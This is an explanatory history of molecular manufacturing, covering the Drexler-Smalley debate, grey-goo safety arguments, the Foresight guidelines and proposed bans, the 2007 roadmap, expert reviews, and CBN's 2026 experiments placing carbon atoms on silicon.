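When Phoenix published his factory design, most people who had heard of molecular manufacturing associated it with swarms. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a cloud of microscopic machines escapes from a laboratory, breeds and hunts people. Scientists who worked on nanoscale materials worried that such stories would reduce public support for their field. One of the most prominent, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, responded that self-copying machines of this kind were impossible.

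Freitas and Merkle record that in May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill calling for a study of safety rules, including rules for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The version that became law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

### Smalley against the nanobot

Smalley published his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001). Its subtitle gives "never" as the date when Drexler's robots will arrive. Freitas and Merkle quote his claim that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each atom in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and that the atoms would stick to them.

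Drexler replied in an open letter that nobody had proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and each atom would stay in place because it was bonded to its neighbours. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced this letter and the three that followed.

Drexler had said that assemblers need no fingers because enzymes and ribosomes work without them. In his first reply, Smalley asked where a self-replicating nanobot would get its enzymes, whether it had a living cell inside with water and nutrients, and how it would detect a damaged enzyme. He argued that a water-based machine would have many weaknesses and couldn't make steel or silicon crystals, while a machine that wasn't water-based would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

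Drexler answered by describing a factory that would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices. It would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", though it could build more factories. Smalley accused him of abandoning real chemistry and wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays. Nearly half of the essay writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

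Smalley and Drexler offered different kinds of reassurance. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, nobody could build the replicator or the factory, since both depend on mechanosynthesis. Drexler dropped the replicator from the manufacturing plan, but his reply left it physically possible.

Smalley's broadest claim, that precise chemistry needs an enzyme-like tool in a liquid, has not held up well. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that in June 2004 Drexler remarked that none of Smalley's supporters had been willing to endorse the claim about water. The Canadian experiments of 2026 bonded pairs of carbon atoms to silicon without water or enzymes. Smalley also suspected that very few reactions would work reliably this way, and a few successes don't settle that. A water-based replicator that can't make steel could still be dangerous, as bacteria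 can be.

Vogel, another scientist whom Freitas and Merkle quote, took a narrower position in 2001. Vogel thought that nanoscale systems would certainly perform many functions, but that a robot that could move about, recognise a chemically complex environment and copy itself would remain "the fabric of dreams". Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers have no use for a machine that combines such abilities, whether or not anyone could build one.

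### The argument in four steps

The Institute of Physics published their paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing", in its journal *Nanotechnology* on 9 June 2004. The title refers to production systems that can rapidly increase their own capacity by making more production equipment. The paper is only four pages long, and its main argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A fabricator can't use mixed biological matter as its input. Something like an ordinary chemical plant must first turn that matter into simple, purified chemicals.
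2. A machine that receives instructions from outside is simpler than one that stores and interprets its own.
3. Large, fixed machinery manufactures more efficiently than small machines that move about.
4. People who want to manufacture things can therefore develop factories from start to finish without ever building a free-range replicator.

The first step is partly a matter of physics. Mechanosynthesis works only when the tool holds a known molecule in a known position, and wood or flesh contains thousands of different molecules jumbled together. But bacteria show that physics doesn't require the chemical plant to be large or separate. The need for an outside plant comes from the published designs, and it is a strong constraint because nobody has designed a miniature plant that could replace it.

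Steps 2 and 3 are about engineering efficiency. Most of the atoms in a self-contained assembler go into its own hull or computer, and a manufacturer with a power supply and regular deliveries of feedstock has no reason to duplicate those parts in every unit. But a factory can't do the job for somebody who wants a machine to spread through a forest. The comparison therefore shows only what a manufacturer would choose.

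Step 4 describes what people can do, and the evidence for it is good. Phoenix's route from one fabricator to a full factory passes through about 60 devices, none of which has to gather its own materials. The floating Merkle-Freitas assembler, another possible starting point, also depends on supplied chemicals. Whether everyone will keep to such a route depends on human motives, about which Phoenix and Drexler offered a judgement but no proof. They wrote that people could use advanced nanotechnology to build dangerous replicators only "with great difficulty and little incentive".

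The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Treder had founded, listed five capabilities that a grey goo machine would have to combine in one small package, which is the difficult part. Freitas (2006) quotes the list in *Molecular Manufacturing*. The table compares these capabilities with what a nanofactory has.

| Capability | What a grey goo machine needs it for | What a nanofactory has |
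|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Travelling through the environment | None |
| Shell | Keeping out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light | One casing around all the fabricators |
| Control | Holding a full set of blueprints and interpreting them | Shared computers, with designs supplied from outside |
| Metabolism | Breaking down random chemicals into simple feedstock | None, since it receives feedstock ready-made |
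| Fabrication | Turning feedstock into new machinery | The fabricators |

A fabricator that broke loose would have only the last of these. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compares it to a light bulb pulled from its socket. A random fault might damage the fabricator further, but it couldn't plausibly add four working systems at once. Living things evolved all five capabilities, but their ancestors were already copying themselves and could pass on each small improvement. A stray fabricator couldn't evolve this way because it has no offspring.

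### What they concluded

Phoenix and Drexler concluded that molecular manufacturing can be made inherently safe from runaway accidents. They wrote that its machines need not be able to move about, use natural resources or change gradually by mutation. They didn't claim that a free-range replicator breaks any physical law. They wrote that the construction of anything resembling one "can and should be prohibited", which suggests they thought such a machine was possible.

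Newspapers had trouble with the distinction. In his 18 June essay *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that a *Sydney Morning Herald* report quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then two sentences later gave his warning about a far more serious danger.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the claim about accidents more strongly, saying in the passage Freitas quotes that developing and using molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident at any point. This fairly describes the factory route, but it doesn't cover a researcher who deliberately builds a foraging machine and then loses control of it.

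It also leaves out a much larger kind of runaway system. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automated factories go on producing after a war because nobody can tell them it is over. Each factory stays in its own territory, but its search teams keep looking for raw materials, and the network keeps expanding. None of the factories moves or eats plants, but the system still runs away because it can find and collect its own inputs. A real version would need mines, refineries, vehicles and power stations, so it would grow much more slowly than a germ and be far easier to notice. But the four steps don't rule it out, which matters if the operator is an AI.

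In his essay, Drexler also looked back at 1986. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. But in hindsight he would have chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", and he suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have begun describing molecular manufacturing in terms of desktop factories sooner. People might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer.

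Drexler wrote that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. That is true of the main design in *Nanosystems*, but the change was far from complete, since Freitas and Merkle published their floating assembler the same year as his essay.

### Weapons that don't copy themselves

Phoenix and Drexler thought that ordinary weapons made in molecular factories were a greater danger than grey goo. They expected such weapons to be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. A missile or a small drone doesn't need a metabolism or a way to reproduce, because the army that uses it also supplies it. They therefore wanted governments to treat the problem as one of military competition and arms control.

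They were also concerned about rapid shifts of power. By Phoenix's figures, ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, able to make about four tonnes of products every three hours. The doublings would take five days at 12 hours each, or ten weeks if the need for new power equipment stretched each one to a week. Nobody has tested these figures, but even the slower pace would give other countries little time to react. In the debate that Baum introduced, Drexler said that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament. Governments that believe this have a strong reason to race, which makes limits harder to agree on.

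### A replicator as a factory product

A nanofactory that can't spread on its own might still build a replicator that can. Freitas includes nanofactories among the machines "that could build replicators". A nanofactory able to duplicate itself can already make fabricators, computers and protective walls, three of the things a free-range replicator needs. Its owner would lack only a design for the rest, especially the metabolism.

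With such a design, the owner wouldn't have to start from a single machine. Freitas's smallest replicator of 2000 has about 70 million atoms and would weigh roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams if it were made of carbon. Phoenix's factory makes four kilograms in a run of three hours, so if it could release its products as loose particles, one run would yield

4,000 grams ÷ (1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ machines,

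or about 350 million for every person alive. One replicator would need 61 doublings to reach that number, which would take two months if it copied itself once a day. The factory removes that wait and lets an attacker release machines in many places at once.

The same calculation gives most attackers a reason not to bother with replication. Someone who can make 3 × 10¹⁸ tiny devices in an afternoon can do enormous harm with devices that never copy themselves, which would be much easier to design. An attacker would need self-copying devices only if the target were too big for factory output. One such factory would take about a hundred billion years to make the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines that Freitas thought the biosphere's carbon would allow. Its owner could build more factories, but would have to supply them all. An attacker who wanted to consume the living world, or credibly threaten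 to, would need machines that fed themselves.

### Who might want one

In his essay, Drexler wrote that there was "no incentive for anyone" to do the engineering for a runaway replicator. His paper with Phoenix had said "little incentive", which is easier to defend. The difference matters because a single builder might be enough.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military value in grey goo and only limited value to terrorists. This seems right for a national army, since the weapon might spread to its own territory. But the centre thought a blackmailer might find it useful, since even one outbreak would be expensive to clean up and might badly disrupt the affected area. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) accepted that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators able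 to spread in nature. He thought they might serve as a nuisance, a targeted weapon or, at worst, a weapon of mass destruction.

The centre was also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, since people release computer viruses with no hope of gain. Freitas adds an example from the journalist Clive Thompson, who in 2004 visited an Austrian programmer whose virus-making program was free online. Thompson typed in a name, chose what damage the virus should do and received a finished three-kilobyte file. Skilled programmers often publish virus code without spreading it themselves, and less skilled people then release it.

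A computer virus is much easier to make than a free-range replicator because it runs on machines that other people have built, powered and connected. Its author doesn't have to invent a metabolism. But the comparison would be more worrying if an expert published a working replicator design, because anyone with an unrestricted factory could then build the machine from the file. The "great difficulty" that Phoenix and Drexler relied on would protect the world only until such a design was published.

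Freitas's own essay also provides evidence of a respectable commercial motive. In 1981 a General Electric scientist patented a genetically engineered microbe that ate oil, and people at first welcomed it as a solution to oil pollution. US authorities soon barred the use of engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories, so researchers improved oil-eating bacteria by other means. After field tests in 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that cleaning up oil with bacteria cost about a fifth as much as earlier methods. Mining companies use other bacteria to extract metals from ore.

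Freitas gives these examples to show that people can manage replicators safely. The examples also show that customers will pay for something that copies itself outdoors and feeds on what it finds there. A replicator that ate spilled oil would need mobility, a shell and a limited metabolism. The incentive to add replication may be modest, because cheap factories would make it practical to spread tonnes of machines that don't copy themselves. But a company that did develop an oil-eating replicator for sale would solve several of the problems an attacker now faces.

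### A factory with a lock

Phoenix had considered dangerous products before he wrote with Drexler. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) observed that most threatening scenarios involve either tiny manufacturing systems that run amok or systems that people use to make destructive products. They proposed a relatively large, self-contained factory under central control, which they thought safe enough for wide use. A factory that size can't float away, which deals with the first danger, but central control has to prevent people from making destructive products.

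For this to work, the factory must refuse some designs. It could easily be limited to an approved list, as some games consoles are, but then inventors would need permission for every new product. Judging unfamiliar designs is harder, because a pump, a protective shell and a small chemical reactor all have innocent uses, and the file for a complicated product might run to hundreds of gigabytes. The safest rule would ban any loose product small enough to drift in the air, but it would also rule out many medical devices.

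A lock is also useful only if nearly every factory has one. The lock could stop a factory from building an unlocked copy of itself. But a government or company with its own first fabricator could build an unlocked factory without anyone's approval, in about 40 days by Phoenix's optimistic schedule. Central control therefore protects against customers and hobbyists much better than against whoever develops the technology. It also gives great power to the people who approve designs and does nothing to ease Drexler's worry about how people will choose to use the technology.

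### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute had been working on voluntary rules since a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The early versions were meant to contain any replicators that developers might build. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped draft them, quote the central rule that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Developers could make a machine depend on an artificial fuel, on "vitamins" absent from nature or on broadcast signals, or they could set a date on which it would stop working.

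To prevent evolution, the guidelines also told developers to encrypt the blueprint so that a single copying error would scramble all of it. An error in an ordinary blueprint usually changes one small part, so a flawed copy may still work and occasionally work better. A scrambled copy could not build anything, so natural selection would have no slightly altered machines to work on. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar as a defence against viruses. He also thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious".

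Neil Jacobstein, who had led the drafting of the guidelines, rewrote them after the 2004 paper. Under version 4, which the Foresight Institute published that autumn, designs for molecular manufacturing should "make no use of self-replicating machines". Other items still allow such machines in "approved and controlled circumstances" if they can't copy themselves in any natural environment.

The new version consists of scorecards on which developers, companies and governments rate themselves. The card for professionals has eight items worth up to five points each, so a laboratory that ignored the rule against self-replicating machines but did everything else perfectly would score 35 out of 40. The institute said that precise scoring wasn't necessary and that it mainly wanted people to start assessing themselves. That is reasonable for a field with no products, but self-assessment wouldn't restrain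 anyone who meant harm.

The definition of a replicator in version 4 also omits the most important point, which is whether the machine gets its feedstock from a supplier or from a forest. It counts any machine that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. Read literally, it would include a nanofactory that had the file for a nanofactory in its memory, and deleting the file would change the machine's status without making it any safer. Jacobstein kept the same two conditions in version 6, in April 2006, though he renamed the machine an "autonomous replicator". A rule based on where a machine gets its materials and energy would identify dangerous machines more accurately.

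### Freitas's narrower ban

In his 2006 essay, Freitas accepted nearly everything in the 2004 paper but objected to the reassurance readers might take from it. He wrote that free-range replicators may be inefficient and unnecessary, but that this doesn't mean nobody will build them. He repeated his proposal from 2000 for a moratorium or legal ban on the most dangerous systems, with lighter regulation for the rest.

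Freitas divides replicators by whether they are "inherently safe". A safe one can't survive mutation or evolve, and it doesn't compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. The main way to make a replicator safe is to combine broadcast control with dependence on supplied vitamins. Freitas would ban any self-copying machine that isn't inherently safe. He compares this to the regulation of explosives, where anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals can use larger fireworks, and only the military can obtain the most powerful plastic explosives.

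He opposed a ban on the whole technology because he thought it would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences. He quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London. This is a weak example, because a law against private experiments didn't stop the British government from developing rockets itself.

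The guidelines make a better case by pointing out that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective still leaves 0.01 per cent who ignore it. If a million groups could build these machines, a hundred would break the ban. But the same arithmetic applies to Freitas's narrower ban, and even one group building free-range replicators may be too many. The narrower ban is still better, because people have less reason to break a law that lets them own a factory, and defenders can prepare openly.

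Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Jacobstein noted that governments have partly controlled nuclear weapons by limiting access to scarce materials, whereas carbon is everywhere. Electricity use wouldn't reveal an offender either, because a four-kilogram run in Phoenix's factory takes about 560 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American household uses in three weeks. Inspectors would instead have to track the factories and the designs people run on them.

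Freitas expected some people to break the law, as they do with narcotics and chemical weapons, so he wanted monitoring and defences in place beforehand. Joy had called such a defence "outlandishly dangerous", and the guidelines partly support him. Jacobstein compared the proposed defences to an immune system and warned that sophisticated attackers might make the defences attack themselves, as happens in autoimmune disease. He also thought that some machines for monitoring the environment and responding to attacks might have to be replicators that depend on outside supplies or signals. Governments would then have a legitimate reason to develop self-copying machines for use outdoors. Such machines would already have several of the capabilities on the centre's list, and they would be safe only as long as nobody removed their need for outside supplies or signals.

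## 2005 to 2026: atomically precise manufacturing in theory and in the laboratory

Since 2005 Drexler has described molecular manufacturing almost entirely in terms of factories. That year he and John Burch, an engineer and animator, released a short film showing the inside of a desktop nanofactory, whose machinery works in a vacuum. According to KurzweilAI's *Drexler’s Nanofactory Design Animation Now Available as Streaming Media* (2005), the machine breaks common molecules apart and reassembles the fragments. Drexler said that quantum chemistry software had confirmed the reactions at critical points in the design. The Foresight Institute gives a laptop computer with a billion processors as an example of what the nanofactory could make.

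By April 2006 Drexler had also published two technical papers. According to Kurzweil Library's *Drexler on Physics and Computation* (2006), one covers the physics of making a wide range of structures quickly and under precise molecular control, and the other covers the software needed to design and simulate such systems. Both the film and the first paper use the term "productive nanosystem" for a nanoscale machine that makes things. Unlike "assembler", the new term wasn't already associated with a small machine that copies itself.

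### The 2007 roadmap

The broadest planning effort of this period was a technology roadmap organised by the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a non-profit corporation that manages several US national laboratories. In *Nanotechnology roadmap published*, a statement on the roadmap's release, Drexler (2007) called it the first broad, multidisciplinary study of how existing laboratory techniques could lead step by step to more advanced ones.

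Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) starts from two existing methods of building small structures. A scanning probe, which moves a fine tip over a surface, could make a pattern of about 100 atoms, one copy at a time. Chemists working with DNA could make objects of about a million atoms, in batches of 100 billion. The DNA strands assembled themselves in solution, so nobody had to guide each one into place. A nanofactory would need to combine the probe's control over placement with the large numbers that DNA assembly can produce.

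The roadmap's timetable runs from 2007. In calendar years, it comes out as follows:

| Expected | What the machines would be | Atoms in a typical product |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2017 | Arrays of probe tips, and self-assembled combinations of DNA, protein and other parts | 10 million |
| 2012–2022 | Tip arrays that build varied three-dimensional structures, and artificial machines that build polymers | 100 million |
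| 2017–2032 | Molecular machines that build solids | 1 billion |
| 2022–2037 | Large arrays of such machines | 10 billion |
| 2022–2037 or later | Arrays big enough to make products weighing about a kilogram | 10²⁶ |

The atom counts in the first two rows are for the DNA and polymer routes, and the roadmap has only question marks for the tip arrays. The input is "small molecules" from the third row on, as in the factory designs of 1992 and 2003.

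The roadmap also argues that a mechanism about 100 nanometres across should be able to move thousands to millions of times a second, fast enough to process its own mass in a day or less. A solid diamond cube of that width contains about 180 million atoms. At one atom per movement, the mechanism would take three minutes to place that many atoms at a million movements a second and about two days at a thousand, so the claim holds for most of the range. A flat array of these mechanisms would need power, coolant, control signals, and a way to bring in feedstock and remove products.

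The executive summary doesn't mention machines that live and copy themselves in nature, but it lists further productive nanosystems among the products, so manufacturing equipment would still make more manufacturing equipment. The contributors admitted that without concrete designs they could say little about the later stages, including how long they would take or what they would cost. They usually assumed that error rates and energy use would be similar to those of living cells. A ribosome inserts a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand, so this assumption was much more cautious than the one error in a trillion that Drexler had hoped for in the early 1990s.

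The early part of the timetable was too optimistic. In 2026, four years after the work in the second row should have been finished, Cowie and colleagues still called it a key challenge to use a probe to reliably build structures that extend away from a surface. The dates for machines that build solids have not yet passed.

### Why the name changed

By 2007 "atomically precise manufacturing" was replacing "molecular manufacturing", partly because Drexler had lost control of the word "nanotechnology". A University of Groningen profile (2013) says that his idea of building things atom by atom inspired a large US funding scheme, which lobby groups then took over to market "nano" creams and window cleaners. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), Drexler writes that the word was "hijacked" to fund nanomaterials research, while public understanding of his proposal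 decayed into confusion and science fiction.

The new name also distinguished the factory from the small, mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation* (1986). GiveWell associates "molecular nanotechnology" with that book and its assemblers, and reports that Drexler considers his analysis of the factory more certain. Drexler also objected to the phrase "atom by atom", because his machines would guide reactive molecules rather than single atoms.

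The new name has also caused some confusion, because people use it in two senses. The roadmap defined atomically precise manufacturing as any technology that makes atomically precise structures under programmable control. By that definition it already exists, in probe microscopes and in the ribosomes of living cells. Drexler usually means something much more ambitious, a factory that turns simple chemicals into a very wide range of large products. Progress in the first sense may help with the second, but a laboratory can announce atomically precise manufacturing without building any part of a nanofactory.

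### 2013 to 2015: common materials and a chemical processor

In 2013 Drexler published *Radical Abundance*, another book for a general audience. Oxford Martin School's *Radical abundance* describes its subject as nanotechnologies that would transform the physical basis of civilisation, affecting medicine, economic development and climate change. In the report *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, published that October, Dennis Pamlin and Drexler trace pollution, resource depletion, climate change and poverty to the physical limits of present technology, and argue that atomically precise manufacturing could change both what people make and how they make it.

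The products in these works are large and familiar. The abstract for a January 2014 talk in Oxford University Scientific Society's *Remaking the 21st Century* (2014) lists solar cells and jet engines, made cheaply from "common materials". The phrase could mean bottled propane or ordinary dirt.

Drexler was more specific a year later, in an interview with Dario Amodei and Nick Beckstead. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) describes a factory that takes in small molecules made of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, silicon and similar elements. Separate stocks of each input would be most convenient, but people in places without industry, such as rural parts of Africa, could use local materials if they also had a chemical processor. The processor would extract the useful elements and deliver them to the factory dissolved in water. Drexler added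 that carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen could come from the air.

The factory still can't use soil or air directly. But with a processor and enough energy, it could run on local materials, so its owner wouldn't necessarily depend on an existing chemical industry for feedstock. How much this matters depends on how big and complicated the processor would be, and Drexler gave no size, weight or design for it.

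He did estimate its energy use, at perhaps five or ten times the theoretical minimum. Burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 9 kilowatt-hours, so recovering that carbon from carbon dioxide in the air takes at least as much. At five to ten times the minimum, it would take 45 to 90 kilowatt-hours, compared with the 1.1 that Drexler's 1992 factory would lose in making a kilogram of product. A factory that took its carbon from the air would therefore use nearly all its energy to make feedstock, while one supplied with propane would get both carbon and fuel from it.

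Drexler also told Open Philanthropy that a nanofactory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. He started with parts a nanometre apart moving at ten centimetres a second, which gives 100 million reactions a second. He divided this by 100 to allow for the larger machinery that has to join the parts. That leaves a million operations a second, the speed he had assumed for the assembler of 1986. The copying time is also the same as the assembler's, since each nanoscale device only has to process about its own mass.

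The estimate assumes enough power and cooling. If the factory is as efficient as the 1992 design, building each kilogram of new factory in 1,000 seconds would give off about 4 kilowatts of heat. A 100-kilogram machine would have to get rid of 400 kilowatts, twice as much as Phoenix's design. As in that design, the equipment around the factory would probably limit how fast factories could multiply.

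On replicators, Drexler said that grey goo "has nothing to do with" factory machinery and that someone would have to make a dangerous product intentionally. He proposed selling "restricted" nanofactories that can make only a narrow range of products. Rebuilding one by hand to make weapons would be very difficult without tools as capable as an unrestricted factory. This is a stronger safeguard than a software lock, though Drexler accepted that existing policies could not effectively stop someone from developing an unrestricted factory independently.

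### The route through proteins

In the interview, Drexler described starting with a machine made of biological molecules that worked in liquid, rather than with the dry, hard machinery of the 1992 factory. Light signals from outside would control motors that moved the machine's head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. Such machines would build more capable ones, and engineers would gradually replace the liquid with mechanical transport.

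This printer would depend on its operators for building blocks and instructions. Random motion in the liquid would carry the blocks to the surface and turn them until they fit. Drexler therefore advised keeping solvents for as long as possible, since a dry factory would need machinery to do everything the liquid does.

In a 2024 post, he argued that artificial intelligence had removed the main obstacle on this route by making proteins much easier to design. The post went out by email on 31 March as *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, but "advanced nanotechnology" in the title was later changed to "generative nanotechnologies". By "generative" he means technology that can make other things, unlike nanomaterials. His other new term, "atomically precise mass fabrication", includes large scale, which the roadmap's definition left out.

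The factory has changed little. Drexler describes arrays of nanoscale devices that bring reactive molecules together and work with larger machines to make objects from a micrometre to a metre wide, weighing anything from nanograms to tons. He doesn't discuss feedstock supply or replicators. He warns that the chain of developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to follow the first engineered protein systems. Better protein design helps with the first step.

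### What outside reviewers concluded

The US National Research Council produced the most authoritative review in 2006, at Congress's request. According to GiveWell, the committee devoted four pages to the subject and did not conclude whether the technology was feasible. It identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it didn't accept them as a reliable basis for prediction. It thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve.

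The committee also explained that ordinary self-assembly would not be enough for complicated products, because an error becomes more likely as the number of parts grows. The Nanofactory Collaboration, the group that Freitas and Merkle started in 2000, quotes this passage. The committee recommended experiments to test the theoretical models, which was sensible because calculation alone can't settle whether they are right. It was endorsing the research, though supporters have sometimes read the recommendations as a broader endorsement, and Drexler called them "favorable" in 2024.

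The Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But GiveWell found only two pages on the subject in the society's report. Those pages mainly concerned the older idea of assemblers, so it was unclear how much of the criticism applied to factories.

The physicist Richard Jones made more specific objections in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004). He argued that scaled-down mechanical engineering has to cope with strong attraction between surfaces, which may make parts stick, and with the constant jostling of molecules, which knocks parts about. Both effects matter little in ordinary machines. He thought these effects would be a particularly serious problem in everyday conditions and less so in a very cold vacuum. He also saw a huge gap between existing technology and the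 goal, and said that even the supporters disagreed about how to cross it.

For its June 2015 assessment, GiveWell interviewed five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone. Most of them found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a well-funded effort might succeed within a decade, and the other three expected it to take longer. Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that soft, biological machines could lead to hard ones, though he couldn't rule it out on technical grounds.

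This was a survey of opinion by non-specialists, who said they hadn't weighed the technical arguments themselves. Two of the five interviewees had written the 2004 paper on safe manufacturing, and Beckstead, who prepared the assessment, had once worked with Drexler. Even so, the assessment left almost every question open. On grey goo, the assessors were highly uncertain whether such machines were feasible, whether nanofactories would help anyone build them, and whether anyone would want to.

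Reviewers have not become much more confident since then. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) calls the field early-stage and criticizes its literature as dominated by older, speculative papers, with too little grounding in recent results or practical limits. This is consistent with Rintamaki's complaint about the shortage of experiments.

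### The diamond programme

The Nanofactory Collaboration tried to produce the missing experiments. Freitas and Merkle wanted to build diamond directly with probe tips, without working with proteins first. In 2007 they completed a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences using nine kinds of molecular tool. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the set could build diamond and graphene, recharge the tools after use, and make all nine tools. This is a kind of closure, but it covers only the reactions, not the machine that moves the tools or the plant that supplies the chemicals.

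The collaboration's first practical goal was to carry out some of these reactions in a laboratory. In October 2008, Moriarty's group began experiments that were due to run for five years, with $3 million from a British research council. The sums were small for such an ambitious goal. Even at its peak, around 2010, the collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at about $0.8 million a year. Its website now uses the past tense to describe its long-term goal of designing and building a nanofactory.

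Freitas and Merkle are also co-authors of the two 2026 papers from CBN Nano Technologies, the Canadian company whose scientists placed carbon pairs on silicon. These experiments are the closest published work to what the designs require. They produced isolated pairs and short chains of carbon atoms attached to silicon, so the company has not yet shown that the method can build diamond.

### How CBN places two carbon atoms

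An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample and measures the tiny electric current between them. CBN reverses this arrangement by moving the building site over the tools. The site is the flat end of a silicon chip, and the tools are molecules standing upright on a silicon surface below. Cowie and colleagues move the chip from one molecule to the next, using each molecule both to image the site and to deliver material to it.

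Each tool has three legs that grip the surface, a rigid cage of atoms, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped by an iodine atom. The operators apply a voltage away from the building site to remove the iodine, which leaves the carbon pair ready to react. They then turn the voltage off and bring the chip towards the tool. On each attempt they go 50 trillionths of a metre closer and take a new picture. When the picture suddenly changes, they know the tool has reacted. They then take a picture of the result with a fresh tool.

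Every transfer uses up a molecule of about 50 atoms to deliver two atoms. Drexler's 1992 minimal assembler had a similar problem with the handles on its feedstock. Chemists also have to synthesise CBN's tools specially, deposit them sparsely on a clean silicon surface and keep them in an extremely good vacuum. People and computers outside the vacuum choose every move.

The group also built upwards by adding a second carbon pair to the first. In simulations, the new pair bonds to the old one, which partly detaches from the silicon, and the four atoms settle into a chain with both ends attached to the surface. The success rates for building two such chains side by side were:

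| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of getting all eight atoms right without a correction. The finished chains remained stable for days. One of the most common errors, seen in 9 of the 351 attempts, was a tool pulling a nearby hydrogen atom off the surface.

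### How tool design changed the results

The second CBN paper shows why a small change in a tool can matter. Blue and colleagues found that on bare silicon, without the protective layer of hydrogen, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

The reason is the relative strength of the bonds. Once the carbon pair touches the silicon, it is bonded to both the tool and the silicon. The group calculated that these two bonds are almost equally strong, at 5.21 electronvolts for the tool and 5.18 for the silicon. Three weaker bonds, of 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts each, hold the silicon atom to its neighbours. If these break one after another, the silicon comes away with the tool.

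To favour removal, the group replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with another carbon atom, which raised the strength of that bond to 5.49 electronvolts. They also shortened the tool's legs. This tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 63 of them at 4 degrees above absolute zero and 100 at 77 degrees above it. The paper attributes this success mostly to the changed atom. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the atom's effect from that of the shorter legs.

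Preparing the surface with a hydrogen layer, which left only the chosen site open to reaction, raised the success rate for delivering carbon from 54 to 93 per cent. Together the two papers support a central assumption behind the factory designs, that engineers can make reactions more reliable by designing better tools and sites.

These results don't show how far the improvement can go. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true error rate of almost 2 per cent. Phoenix thought a fabricator would need to do better than one error in 25 million. Demonstrating this by counting would take about 75 million operations without a mistake, or more than 140 years at one operation a minute.

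CBN's operators can partly compensate by looking for errors. In some attempts to remove silicon, a second atom came loose and stayed on the surface, and they could pick it up with another tool. Blue and colleagues call this a preliminary form of error correction. It works because the microscope takes a picture after every step, but each picture usually takes a minute or more. The factory designs assume about a million operations a second and, in Phoenix's case, no sensors.

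The experiments also took place in a very cold vacuum, where Jones expected the fewest problems, so their success doesn't answer his doubts about warm machines. The tests at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, are a step toward warmer operation. But the tools in these experiments hardly move, apart from flexing, and a full-sized microscope does all the positioning. Nobody has tested whether bearings, arms and conveyors as small as these tools would stick, wear out or overheat after running for months.

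### Copying with DNA

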